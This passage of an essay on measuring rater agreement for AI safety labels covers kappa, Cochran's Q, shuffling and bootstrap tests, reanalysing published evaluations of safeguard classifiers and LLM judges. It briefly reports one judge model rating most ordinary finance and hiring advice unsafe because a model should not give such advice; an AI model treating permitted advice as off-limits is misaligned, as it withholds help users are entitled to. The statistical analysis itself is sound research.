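Conversely, perfect agreement in a small study can be hard to tell from luck. If two raters each flag one output out of 20 and choose the same one, kappa is 1, but two people choosing at random would also match once in 20 attempts on average.

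The objection applies to any test against chance, including tests of kappa. *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients* distinguishes between using kappa to test whether raters label independently and using it to measure how much they agree. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* tests Fleiss's kappa at the 5% level against the hypothesis that agreement is due to chance, then interprets its size on Landis and Koch's scale. The size is more informative than the test result, because almost any positive kappa becomes statistically significant with enough ratings.

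### Obviously safe outputs and the null hypothesis

The shuffle treats every output as equally likely to receive a given rater's flags, which is rarely plausible. Raters can often tell at a glance that many outputs don't need a flag, and each such output makes the null hypothesis easier to reject.

Adding 99,000 unanimous passes to the running example leaves Q across raters unchanged but raises Q across outputs from 1,954 to about 200,000, on 99,999 degrees of freedom. Kappa rises only from 0.474 to 0.500. The raters' verdicts on the original outputs are the same, but raters flagging at random would now spread the same number of flags over a hundred times as many outputs and would almost never flag the same one.

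Carletta noticed a version of this problem in transcripts. Kappa for the same boundaries depends on whether the researcher counts every gap between clauses, words or even speech sounds as a possible boundary. Carletta advised choosing the units sensibly and using comparable units in studies that will be compared.

Deleting the easy outputs after they have been labelled doesn't solve the problem, because it selects for disagreement. If a researcher removed every output on which A, B and C were unanimous, kappa for the remaining 75 would be −0.39. Pommerening and colleagues, who studied how foresters choose trees to fell, also reject analysing agreement after removing the trees that all the raters treated alike. A researcher who wants to leave out trivial cases has to identify them without looking at the labels.

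### One rater or a panel

Passonneau and Litman agreed in 1997 that significance and reliability are different. They sorted their 140 readers into pairs who had marked similar numbers of boundaries and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each pair. The values ranged from −0.3 to 0.9 and averaged 0.34, far below the usual standards, even though Q was significant for every transcript.

They argued, however, that because the study's purpose was to combine seven readers' boundaries into a single set, it should measure whether a different seven would produce the same set, rather than how reliable individual readers were. The readers were untrained and had loose instructions, and the share of possible places they marked as boundaries ranged from 5.5% to 41.3%.

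No transcript had the 14 readers needed for two groups of seven, but four transcripts had eight. For each of these, Passonneau and Litman split the readers at random into two groups of four and counted a place as a boundary if at least three of the four had marked it. Alpha between the two groups was 0.50, 0.60, 0.73 and 0.50, averaging 0.58. They expected alpha to be higher between groups of seven.

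That expectation is reasonable. Psychologists have a standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, for how reliability increases when several raters' scores are added together:

reliability of n raters together = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If 0.34 is a fair estimate of r, the number of readers who mark each place has a reliability of 0.67 with four readers and 0.78 with seven. These figures are for the full count. Reducing the count to a yes or no loses information, which may be why the groups of four reached 0.58.

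For A, B and C, whose r is 0.478, the formula gives 0.73 for the number of flags an output receives. So whether they agree well enough depends partly on how the developer uses their labels. If all three rate every output and the developer ranks outputs by the number of flags, the relevant figure is 0.73. If all three rate only a sample and then divide the remaining outputs among themselves, each remaining output gets one label, and the relevant figure is 0.478 or, because C is stricter than the others, the slightly lower kappa.

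Q pools the whole table, so a significant result can hide weak evidence at some levels of agreement. Passonneau and Litman used a version of the test to decide how many of seven readers had to mark a place before it counted as a real boundary, and they concluded that three was enough. An average transcript had about 20 places with at least three marks and 12 with at least four, so about eight had exactly three. But if seven readers each marked 16% of 100 places at random, about seven places would get exactly three marks, and only one or two would get four or more. The places with exactly three marks are therefore almost no evidence of consensus, although the evidence is strong for places with four or more.

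The running example has the same problem. Shuffling alone would produce about half as many outputs with exactly two flags as the raters did, so a significant Q does not justify a developer in treating two flags out of three as proof of a real problem.

### When the chi-squared p-value is wrong

The p-values so far have come from the chi-squared distribution, which only approximates what shuffling would produce. The approximation works best when the table has many rows and each column contains a reasonable number of 1s. For Q across outputs, the rows are raters, and most studies have only a few. If unsafe outputs are rare, most columns also contain no 1s.

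Suppose three raters each flag 4 of 200 outputs. All three flag one output in common, and their other nine flags fall on nine different outputs. Percent agreement is 97.0%, kappa is 0.23 and Q is 292 on 199 degrees of freedom. According to the chi-squared distribution, p is about 0.00002. The exact probability that shuffling would produce a Q at least this large is 0.0022, more than a hundred times higher.

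The reason is that Q can take only a few values here. Once the raters' flag totals are fixed, Q depends only on how many times two raters flagged the same output. (An output that all three flagged counts three times, once for each pair.) Each match adds about 34 to Q, whereas the chi-squared distribution with 199 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 20.

| Matches between two raters' flags | Percent agreement | Kappa | Q | p (chi-squared) | p (shuffling) |
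|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | −0.02 | 191 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 96.3% | 0.06 | 225 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.15 | 259 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 0.23 | 292 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

At the 5% level, both methods lead to the same conclusion in every row. At the 1% level, their conclusions differ for two matches. The chi-squared distribution is most misleading when someone quotes a tiny p-value as overwhelming evidence. If three raters each flag one of 1,000 outputs, and two of them pick the same one, the chi-squared p-value is below 10⁻³⁰, but the true probability of such a coincidence is about 0.003.

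Having few raters also makes the chi-squared p-value inaccurate when flags are common, but the error is in the opposite direction. If the raters flag equally often, the variance of Q under shuffling is 2(N − 1)(n − 1)/n, while the chi-squared distribution has variance 2(N − 1). With three raters the true variance is a third smaller, so the chi-squared p-value for a moderately high Q is usually too large. With seven raters the true variance is only a seventh smaller.

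Software may not warn users about this. Tate and Brown compared chi-squared with exact probabilities in small samples in 1970 and offered a rule of thumb for when the approximation is good enough. VSNi's statistics package Genstat uses an exact test by default only when each sample has fewer than four values and the whole table has fewer than 24. The table of three raters and 200 outputs has 600 values, so Genstat would use chi-squared unless the user chose otherwise. But 588 of those values are passes, so counting values does little to guard against a poor approximation.

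### The shuffling test

A researcher can avoid the approximation by doing the shuffling. In an early example from 1997, Passonneau and Litman created seven imaginary readers, each marking as many boundaries as one of the real readers but in random places. They repeated this many times and printed one result, chosen at random, beside the real data. In the random chart, few places had three marks and none had more, while in the real data six places had at least five. Passonneau and Litman used the chart as an illustration and took their p-values from chi-squared, but counting the random results would have given a p-value directly.

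For safety labels, the test goes as follows.

1. Count each rater's flags.
2. Count the matches in the real data, meaning the number of times that two raters flagged the same output.
3. For each rater separately, put the same number of flags on randomly chosen outputs, with no more than one per output.
4. Count the matches again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 10,000.
6. Count the shuffles that produced at least as many matches as the real data, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

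The 1 in the last step counts the real data, which is one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents the p-value from being zero.

In the running example, none of the 10,000 shuffles would come close to the real total of 75 matches, so the p-value would be 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. More shuffles would make it smaller but wouldn't change the conclusion.

The p-value would be the same if the researcher calculated Q, percent agreement, Fleiss's kappa or AC1 in steps 2 and 4 instead of counting matches. Shuffling does not change how many flags each rater makes, and every chance term depends only on those numbers, so all of these statistics rise whenever the number of matches rises. The dispute about kappa and AC1 is about how to describe the amount of agreement, and does not affect whether agreement exceeds what shuffling would produce.

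Testing whether agreement exceeds chance is useful when a paper reports only a high coefficient. The two doctors who checked reference answers for *BANTMEDQA* had an AC1 of 0.894, but randomly shuffling their flags would produce an AC1 at least that high about three times in four.

With two raters, researchers can calculate the p-value exactly, without random shuffles. Shan and Wilding (2014), in *Powerful Exact Unconditional Tests for Agreement between Two Raters with Binary Endpoints*, explain that an exact test with both raters' totals fixed is guaranteed to keep its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, unlike the usual large-sample test of Cohen's kappa. They prefer exact tests that do not fix the totals, because these are more likely to detect real agreement. Fixing the totals does have an advantage for safety labels, since nobody can then attribute the result to how often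 the raters flag.

Shuffling can also deal with the obviously safe outputs. If a researcher knows in advance that half of the outputs are recipes and spreadsheet formulas, they can restrict step 3 so that each rater's flags move only among outputs of the same kind. The raters who recognised the harmless half and guessed about the rest would then agree about as much as in the shuffled data, so their result would usually not be significant. This stricter version tests whether the raters agree about anything beyond the kind of output. It needs categories that do not depend on the labels, such as the topic of the prompt.

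Carletta's objection applies to all of these versions. Even the raters with a kappa of 0.05 would pass an exact test if they labelled enough outputs. The shuffling test rules out luck, but kappa or positive agreement is needed to measure how much the raters agree.

### A test that counted pairs of people

Researchers who design gesture controls have argued about another test built on Cochran's Q. In their studies, participants see the effect of a command, such as a television getting louder, and propose a gesture for it. A gesture that many people propose is probably easy to guess. Designers also want to know whether people agree more about some commands than others.

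Vatavu and Wobbrock proposed a test for this, V_rd, in *Formalizing Agreement Analysis for Elicitation Studies* (2015). It is Cochran's Q with commands as the columns and pairs of participants as the rows. A pair gets a 1 if both people proposed the same gesture for the command and a 0 otherwise. In one study, 18 participants proposed gestures for changing television channels. Of the pairs, 60.1% agreed on a gesture for the next channel and 51.6% on one for the previous channel. The difference was significant at the 5% level under V_rd.

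Eighteen people make 153 pairs, and the test treats these as 153 independent observations. Tsandilas (2018), in *Fallacies of Agreement*, pointed out that they are not independent. If Ann proposed the same gesture as both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol must agree with each other. One person with unusual taste also affects 17 pairs.

Tsandilas used simulations to estimate how often V_rd gives a significant result when agreement does not differ. In each run, 20 simulated participants proposed gestures for two commands about which people agreed equally often, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant in about 5% of runs. With proposals drawn from the data of a real study of keyboard gestures, V_rd was significant in 41% of runs on average, ranging from 12% to 68% depending on the command.

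Vatavu and Wobbrock (2022), in *Clarifying Agreement Calculations and Analysis for End-User Elicitation Studies*, rejected another of Tsandilas's criticisms, that gesture studies should correct agreement for chance. They argued that participants who invent their own gestures differ from raters who choose among fixed labels, and that any chance agreement between participants is offset by chance disagreement. However, their own simulations supported Tsandilas on the false positives. V_rd gave a false positive in 36% of runs on average (range 19% to 56%). Changing its degrees of freedom reduced this to 6.3%, but they had no mathematical proof that the change was right.

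They now recommend the bootstrap, which was wrong in 4.9% of their runs. It draws new samples from the original data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference in agreement each time to see how much it varies. Tsandilas had also recommended resampling. For comparisons within one group of participants, he preferred the jackknife, which leaves out one person at a time. The two sides still disagree about chance correction, but neither recommends the original test.

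Q across outputs does not have this fault, because its rows are raters, not pairs of raters. But a safety researcher could easily introduce it by using pairs as rows when testing whether raters agree more about one model than another. Twenty raters make 190 pairs, so the table would look like a lot of data. With only two labels, the pairs depend on each other even more than they do for gestures. If we know whether each of the other 19 raters agreed with the first one about an output, we can work out all 190 comparisons, because any two raters who both disagreed with the first must have given the same label.

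## What do published ratings of AI outputs show after correction for chance?

Papers that rate AI outputs often print percent agreement and kappa without the table of labels behind them. Readers can recover part of that table themselves. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

For the running example this is (0.95 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474), or 90.5%. With two labels, chance agreement in turn gives the share p of the rarer one:

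p = [1 − √(2 × chance agreement − 1)] / 2,

which is 5% here. The last step gives positive agreement on the rarer label:

positive agreement = p + kappa × (1 − p).

That is 0.05 + 0.474 × 0.95 = 0.50, the same figure as counting flags gave. These formulas are exact for Fleiss's kappa and nearly exact for Krippendorff's alpha. For Cohen's kappa, they are close unless the two raters use the label at very different rates. The formulas don't show which of the two labels is rare, so the reader has to work that out from the rest of the paper.

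### People compared with people

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested how Arabic language models respond to harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. To check their automated graders, they had two experts label 1,440 responses from three models. About half of the sample came from responses that at least one automated safety classifier had flagged, so unsafe responses were much more common than in the models' ordinary output. After a third person settled the disagreements, 610 responses (42%) counted as unsafe.

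The experts recorded whether each response was safe, whether it was a refusal and which variety of Arabic it was in.

| Question | Percent agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement | Rarer label and its share | Positive agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 85.8% | 0.714 | 50% | Unsafe, about 45% | 0.84 |
| Is it a refusal? | 90.8% | 0.669 | 72% | Refusal, 17% | 0.72 |
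| Which variety is it in? | 98.1% | 0.419 | 97% | Any regional variety, 1.6% | At most 0.43 |

Going down the table, percent agreement rises and kappa falls because the labels differ in how common they are. The experts disagreed about safety on 204 responses, while two people labelling at random at the same rates would have disagreed on about 714. For refusal, the figures were 132 and about 399. The experts therefore disagreed 71% less often than chance about safety and 67% less often about refusal. If refusals had been as common as unsafe responses, a kappa of 0.669 would have meant agreement of about 84%, slightly below the agreement on safety.

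The confidence intervals for the two kappas overlap (0.68 to 0.75 for safety, 0.61 to 0.72 for refusal), so the experts may have been equally good at both tasks. What the correction removes is the appearance that they were better at spotting refusals. (The 17% must be refusals and not the opposite, because 42% of the responses were unsafe and a refusal contains nothing a malicious user could use.)

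The experts could choose from six varieties, so the two-label formulas don't apply directly to the third question. But chance agreement of 97% means that each expert labelled about 98.4% of the responses as Modern Standard Arabic, so together they used about 47 regional labels. They disagreed on 27 responses, and every disagreement involved at least one of those labels. The experts can therefore have agreed on a regional label for at most 10 responses.

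Abdelnasser and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the scarcity of regional responses. Scarcity does lower kappa, but that doesn't mean the experts agreed well about the regional responses. The main conclusion, that the models favor Modern Standard Arabic, still holds because 98% of their responses were in it. The breakdown of the other 22 responses (15 Moroccan, 4 Egyptian, 2 Lebanese and 1 Syrian) is less reliable, because the person who settled disagreements chose more than half of those labels.

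This study gives the best evidence discussed here on the unsafe label. When one expert called a response unsafe, the other agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance.

Clinicians agreed nearly as well when judging whether chatbots respond safely to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play the users in 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked about suicidal thoughts. Of their 1,350 labels, 34% were "suboptimal but low potential for harm", 31% "best practice", 24% "high potential for harm" and 12% "not relevant".

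The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings, so Bentley and colleagues report disagreement 25% of the time. Disagreement was lower when counted in pairs, at 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%. The clinicians used all four labels regularly, so chance agreement was only about 28%, far below the observed 83%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

The published counts also give a range for agreement about harm. The clinicians used the harm label 322 times, and each use can be compared with two colleagues' labels, which makes 644 comparisons. The most common disagreement, in 63 pairs, was between "high potential for harm" and "best practice". Another 51 pairs split between "best practice" and "suboptimal", so they did not involve the harm label. The other 115 disagreements may have involved it. Positive agreement on harm was therefore between 0.72 and 0.90, compared with 0.24 expected by chance.

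That result comes mostly from two of the five questions. The clinicians gave 279 of the 322 harm labels because a chatbot failed to ask about suicidal thoughts or failed to steer the user towards human help. They gave only four for a chatbot's handling of the first signs of risk and two for an unsupportive manner, so the study contains hardly any evidence on whether clinicians agree about those failures. Pooling the questions also raises alpha, because a rater who knew only that chatbots often fail to ask about suicidal thoughts and are rarely unsupportive would agree with colleagues more often than expected by chance.

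The next study has the opposite problem, because its high percentages rest on very few rare labels. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find, classify and summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers then checked whether samples of its output were correct. They were not rating safety, but errors were rare, as unsafe outputs usually are.

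| What the researchers checked | Items | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the harm affected | 14 | 85.7% | 0.000 | 0.835 |
| Why the author had posted | 12 | 75.0% | 0.000 | 0.680 |
| How severe the harm seemed | 8 | 87.5% | 0.000 | 0.858 |
| Whether the summary was factual | 100 | 92.0% | 0.292 | 0.910 |
| Whether the summary was complete | 100 | 93.0% | 0.190 | 0.923 |

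The three zeros arose because one researcher accepted every item, which makes kappa zero whatever the other does. The other researcher rejected two items in the first row, three in the second and one in the third. These six rejections, none of which the first researcher shared, can't show whether the two would agree about errors. Rowe and colleagues cite AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability at every stage, but on these items both figures reflect only agreement that output was correct.

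The summaries are more informative because there were 100 of them. Kappa and percent agreement together imply that the two researchers made 12 rejections for factual errors in total, and that both rejected the same summary in only two cases. For completeness, they made nine rejections and both rejected the same summary once. Positive agreement was therefore 0.33 for factuality and 0.22 for completeness. When one researcher rejected a summary, the other was more likely to accept it than reject it, which matters if the aim is to learn what kinds of mistake the model makes. The 93% that passed on factuality after discussion is still reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that most summaries are good.

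In the same project, researchers judged whether each of 100 posts described an AI harm. They agreed on 90.0% of the posts, and kappa was 0.783. Rowe and colleagues had sampled equal numbers of posts that the model had accepted and rejected. Chance agreement was 54%, and positive agreement works out at about 0.86. Of the three larger checks, this one had the lowest percentage agreement but by far the strongest agreement on the rarer label.

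The only published figure for OpenAI's clinicians is their agreement of 71–77%, and working out what share of responses they called undesirable takes a second figure. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was a fifth.

### Models compared with people

Researchers collect these human labels mainly to test automated judges. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the final labels on their 1,440 responses with the verdicts of several safeguard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They published each model's accuracy and the share of unsafe responses it caught. Those figures and the number of unsafe labels, 610, are enough to calculate kappa.

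| Safeguard | Accuracy | Unsafe responses caught | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 0.69 |
| Majority vote of three safeguards | 67.8% | 28.5% | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 0.05 |
| FanarGuard (120 responses only) | 84.2% | 29.2% | 0.35 |

Qwen3Guard and FanarGuard have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen3Guard caught 543 of 610 unsafe responses and FanarGuard caught 7 of 24. FanarGuard's smaller sample was 80% safe, so a program that passed every response would have come within about four points of FanarGuard's 84.2% accuracy. Abdelnasser and colleagues make this comparison and warn against reading that score as skill at detection. They make the same point about PolyGuard, which beat such a program by only 1.4 points.

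The majority vote did much worse than Qwen3Guard alone. A response needed two flags out of three to count as unsafe, and two of the three safeguards seldom flagged anything.

Qwen3Guard also labels whether each response is a refusal, and these labels matched the final human labels 72.6% of the time. The experts' figures imply that 12% to 21% of the responses were refusals, depending on how the third person settled the disputes. Qwen3Guard therefore did worse than a program that never reported a refusal, which would have matched the human labels at least 79% of the time.

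The automated judges of suicide-related conversations did better. Bentley and colleagues gave four language models the same instructions as the clinicians and compared each model's labels with those chosen by most clinicians. Alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. The majority label was "high potential for harm" 106 times, and the judges matched it 82 to 90 times. That is good evidence of agreement on the harm label, but the judges still missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that worried clinicians most. The GPT-4o judge disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, almost exactly as often as the clinicians disagreed with each other.

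Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, the judges matched the preferences of human experts on 79% to 85% of items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement.

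Chance agreement can't account for the whole gap between the match rate and kappa. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a match rate of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives 69%, which would require one label to dominate. But Norman and colleagues describe the labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as balanced, and three equally common labels give chance agreement of 33%. They also suggest that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it.

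More likely, the two figures cover different items. The match rate excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement was about 33%, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included. Roughly half of the gap between the match rate and kappa would then come from including ties, and the rest from correcting for chance.

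The other two benchmarks in the study fit the ordinary arithmetic of chance correction better. On RewardBench, the judges chose between a good answer and a bad one shown in random order, so chance agreement was close to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time, and its kappa was 0.879, close to the 0.886 expected if chance agreement were exactly 50% (2 × 0.943 − 1). None of the three benchmarks has a rare "unsafe" label, so the study provides no evidence about agreement on such labels. Its recommendation to publish kappa beside the match rate is sound, provided that both are calculated on the same items.

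### Models compared with models

Some evaluations have no human labels and rely on agreement among several models. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge the same two sets of GPT-4o mini responses. One set contained responses to 300 requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance and hiring, and the other contained responses to 56 requests about violence and crime.

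| Responses in English | Percent agreement | Alpha | Rarer label and its share | Positive agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | Unsafe, 15% | 0.11 |
| Advice: is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | Refusal, 0.2% | 0.40 |
| Violence: is it safe? | 92% | 0.60 | Unsafe, 11% | 0.65 |
| Violence: is it a refusal? | 95.5% | 0.90 | Not a refusal, about 35% | 0.93 |

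The six judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more than if they had flagged it at random. Their disagreement came more from different standards than from carelessness. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other five judges rated most of it safe. Averaging their verdicts would hide this disagreement about what "safe" means.

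In the second row, the raters agreed almost perfectly, and an alpha of 0.40 would be "fair" or "moderate" by the usual scales. Neither number is very informative, because there were almost no refusals. Nearly the same figures would result if three of the six raters had labeled one response a refusal and no rater had used the label anywhere else. Alpha for the same question ranged from 0.05 to 0.60 across the six languages in the study, as one would expect when the statistic depends on one or two responses.

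The responses about violence give much better evidence. When one judge called a response unsafe, another did so about 65% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance. The 65% is a rough estimate, because there were only 56 responses and only about a tenth of the labels were "unsafe".

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how consistently each judge labelled the same advice after translation into five other languages. Haiku's safety labels matched 80.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Command A's matched 98.7% of the time, but with an alpha of 0.09. Command A must therefore have called fewer than 1% of the responses unsafe, and it seldom flagged the same advice again after translation. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, labelled all of them safe in every language, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined. Haiku had the lowest percentage agreement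 but was the most consistent in which responses it flagged.

A single judge that always gives the same rating can also distort an average kappa. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three models label answers to mental-health questions. The average kappa was 0.118. All three models rarely used the label "Resource", which applied to answers that suggested laboratory tests or a specialist.

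| Pair of evaluators | Percent agreement on "Resource" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.6% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.2% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.2% | 0.375 |

These six numbers are consistent with Llama never using the label, OLMo giving it to 2.4% of answers, Qwen giving it to 3.8%, and both OLMo and Qwen giving it to the same 1.2%. In that case, the two zeros show only that Llama was useless for finding such answers. OLMo and Qwen agreed far more often than chance, with a positive agreement of 0.39. An average kappa describes neither Llama's failure nor the agreement between OLMo and Qwen well.

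The evaluators agreed so weakly that the choice of evaluator could reverse a result. OLMo's ratings showed that patients who gave few details received more advice to seek medical care than patients who gave plenty, while Qwen's ratings of the same answers showed that they received less. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that a study without known correct labels should use several evaluators and publish their agreement.

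Sometimes a study's procedure removes the outputs that raters could have agreed deserved the rare label. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a prompt until a small language model fails the task, for instance by writing a long answer when the prompt demanded three sentences. Three larger models judge each attempt as a pass or a fail, and "pass" is the rare label. Each pair of judges agreed on 80% or 87% of outputs, but kappa was between −0.05 and −0.11.

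Khandelwal reports a sample of 45 prompts, but the agreement figures match a sample of 30, the size of the pilot study. If the sample was 30, one judge passed one output, the other two passed three each, and no two judges passed the same output. Khandelwal attributes the low kappa to the small number of passes and recommends reporting how often the judges disagreed on each type of task.

Besides scarcity, the way outputs were selected is part of the reason. The calculation uses only one output per prompt, the first that counted as a failure. Whenever all three judges passed an output, the program left it out of the calculation and tried again. Instruction-following prompts needed 2.4 attempts on average, so there were earlier outputs that the judges may well have agreed to pass. Selecting only confirmed failures would push kappa towards zero or below even for excellent judges, so these figures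 can't show whether the judges agree about passes.

The four judges in the suicide-risk study avoided both problems, because each used several labels regularly and all of them rated the complete set. Their alpha was 0.78, and individual pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. When Bentley and colleagues ran the same judge five times, the runs agreed more closely than the different judges had, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98.

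### Where Cochran's Q appears

All seven studies measure agreement with kappa or alpha. In research on AI outputs, Cochran's Q usually compares models rather than raters, as in *RefusalBench*.

Abdelnasser and colleagues use McNemar's test, the two-column form of Q, to compare varieties of Arabic. Each row is a prompt, and the columns record whether Qwen3Guard flagged a model's response to the standard version and to a regional version. On intellectual property, it flagged ALLaM 2's response to only the Moroccan Arabic version of 42 prompts and to only the Modern Standard Arabic version of 13, a significant difference. The researchers don't interpret comparisons in which fewer than six prompts were flagged in just one version. This is sensible because an exact test on five such prompts can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five were flagged in the same version.

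The three-evaluator study comes closest to using Q on raters. Liu and colleagues found that the evaluators applied the labels at significantly different rates, which is what Q across raters tests. The shares recovered above for "Resource" are enough to calculate Q both across raters and across outputs. In a sample of 1,000 answers with those shares, Q across raters would be about 44 on 2 degrees of freedom, because Llama never used the label and Qwen used it more than OLMo. Q across outputs would be about 1,375 on 999 degrees of freedom, because OLMo and Qwen often gave the label to the same answers. Both results would be highly significant, and every pair of evaluators would agree on at least 96% of answers. Yet Fleiss's kappa would be 0.18, and when one evaluator gave an answer the label, another would do so only one time in five.

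## How should outputs be sampled when unsafe ones are rare?

Several of the published studies could not show whether their raters agreed about the rare label, because the raters had hardly used it. Rating a few hundred more outputs at random seldom fixes this. If 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe and two people rate the same 300, the sample will contain three unsafe outputs on average. About 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049) it will contain none, and then no coefficient can measure agreement about unsafe outputs.

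### How wide the intervals are

Suppose the two raters each flag 3 of the 300 outputs, including 2 that they both flag. Percent agreement is 99.3%, positive agreement is 0.67 and kappa is 0.66, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. But all the evidence about how well they agree on flags comes from four outputs, two that both raters flagged and two that only one did.

Four flagged outputs are too few for a precise estimate of agreement, as a confidence interval shows. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* gives a method for tasks where the items that both raters left unmarked can't be counted, and its coefficient has the same formula as positive agreement. The Jaccard coefficient J (the share of outputs flagged by either rater that both flagged) is a proportion, so any standard interval for a proportion works, and 2J / (1 + J) converts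 its endpoints to positive agreement. For 2 out of 4, the exact 95% interval for J is 0.07 to 0.93, which gives 0.13 to 0.97 for positive agreement. Kappa's interval is almost the same, 0.12 to 0.96, because kappa approaches positive agreement as flags become rare.

| Outputs rated by both | Flagged by both | Flagged by one | Positive agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.97 |
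| 1,500 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.73 |

Two people would each have to read 15,000 outputs to estimate positive agreement to within about 0.07. The same paper tested its intervals in simulations with 20 to 200 marked items. At these flag rates, finding that many marked items would require 1,500 to 15,000 outputs.

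Researchers with three or more raters need the variance of Fleiss's kappa to judge how precise it is, but common software has supplied the wrong variance. Gwet (2020) explains in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a widely used formula from 1979 assumes raters label at random, so it is suitable only for testing whether agreement is zero. In Gwet's simulation, with samples of 10 to 50 subjects, "95%" intervals from the old formula contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals from Gwet's replacement. For the running example, whose kappa is 0.474, the old formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.51 and the new one gives 0.37 to 0.58.

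Gwet's formula calculates how much each output raises or lowers kappa, then takes the variance of those effects. In the running example, the 20 outputs that all three raters flagged account for 71% of the variance, and the 905 that nobody flagged account for about 0.02%. The precision of kappa therefore depends almost entirely on the flagged outputs. With the safer model, every kind of flagged output is one-fifth as common, and the interval widens to between 0.27 and 0.72 even though A, B and C still label 1,000 outputs.

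AC1 usually has a much narrower interval. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* (2026), three people scored signs of animal welfare, and the intervals were mostly wide for kappa and alpha but narrow for AC1. The narrower interval is no advantage when flags are rare, because AC1 stays close to 1 no matter how rarely the raters agree on a flag.

### Bootstrapping over outputs

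The bootstrap produces an interval without a variance formula. For the running example, a computer would resample the 1,000 outputs with replacement several thousand times, keeping each output's three labels together (unlike the shuffling test, which separates them), and calculate kappa for each sample. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those kappas.

This works well if the sample contains plenty of flags, but the bootstrap can only draw from outputs already in the sample. Suppose two raters of 300 outputs had both flagged only the same three. Positive agreement would be 1 in every resample that contained a flag, and undefined in the roughly 5% that did not. The bootstrap interval would run from 1 to 1, while the exact interval for 3 matches out of 3 runs from 0.45 to 1. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* found a similar problem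 with a measure of agreement between two ways of sorting items into clusters. When a sample showed perfect agreement, a formula-based interval had zero width and missed the true value unless true agreement was also perfect. The bootstrap also became less reliable as true agreement approached its maximum.

Bootstrap intervals are also misleading when raters have no flags in common. The two people who checked 500 rewritten questions for *BANTMEDQA* each flagged five, with no overlap. No resample of their labels could contain a shared flag, so a bootstrap interval could never include a positive kappa. The exact interval for their positive agreement, however, runs from 0 to 0.47. Software may not warn about this problem. In *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators*, one version of the bootstrap still returned intervals for pi and kappa when the raters had no matches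 on one of the labels.

If nobody flags anything, every bootstrap resample will also contain no flags, so the bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty. If 300 outputs receive no flags, the flag rate is probably below about 1%, but this is no evidence of whether the raters would agree on an unsafe output.

### Enriched sampling

Raters can find unsafe outputs with fewer labels if a screen, such as a keyword list or an automated classifier, first sorts all the outputs into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. The raters then label all or a large share of the suspicious outputs and a small random share of the rest.

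Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe. The screen selects 400 outputs, including 84 of the unsafe ones, so the other 9,600 include 16. The developer has people rate all 400 selected outputs and 600 of the others. This sample of 1,000 contains about 85 unsafe outputs, compared with about 10 in a simple random sample of the same size.

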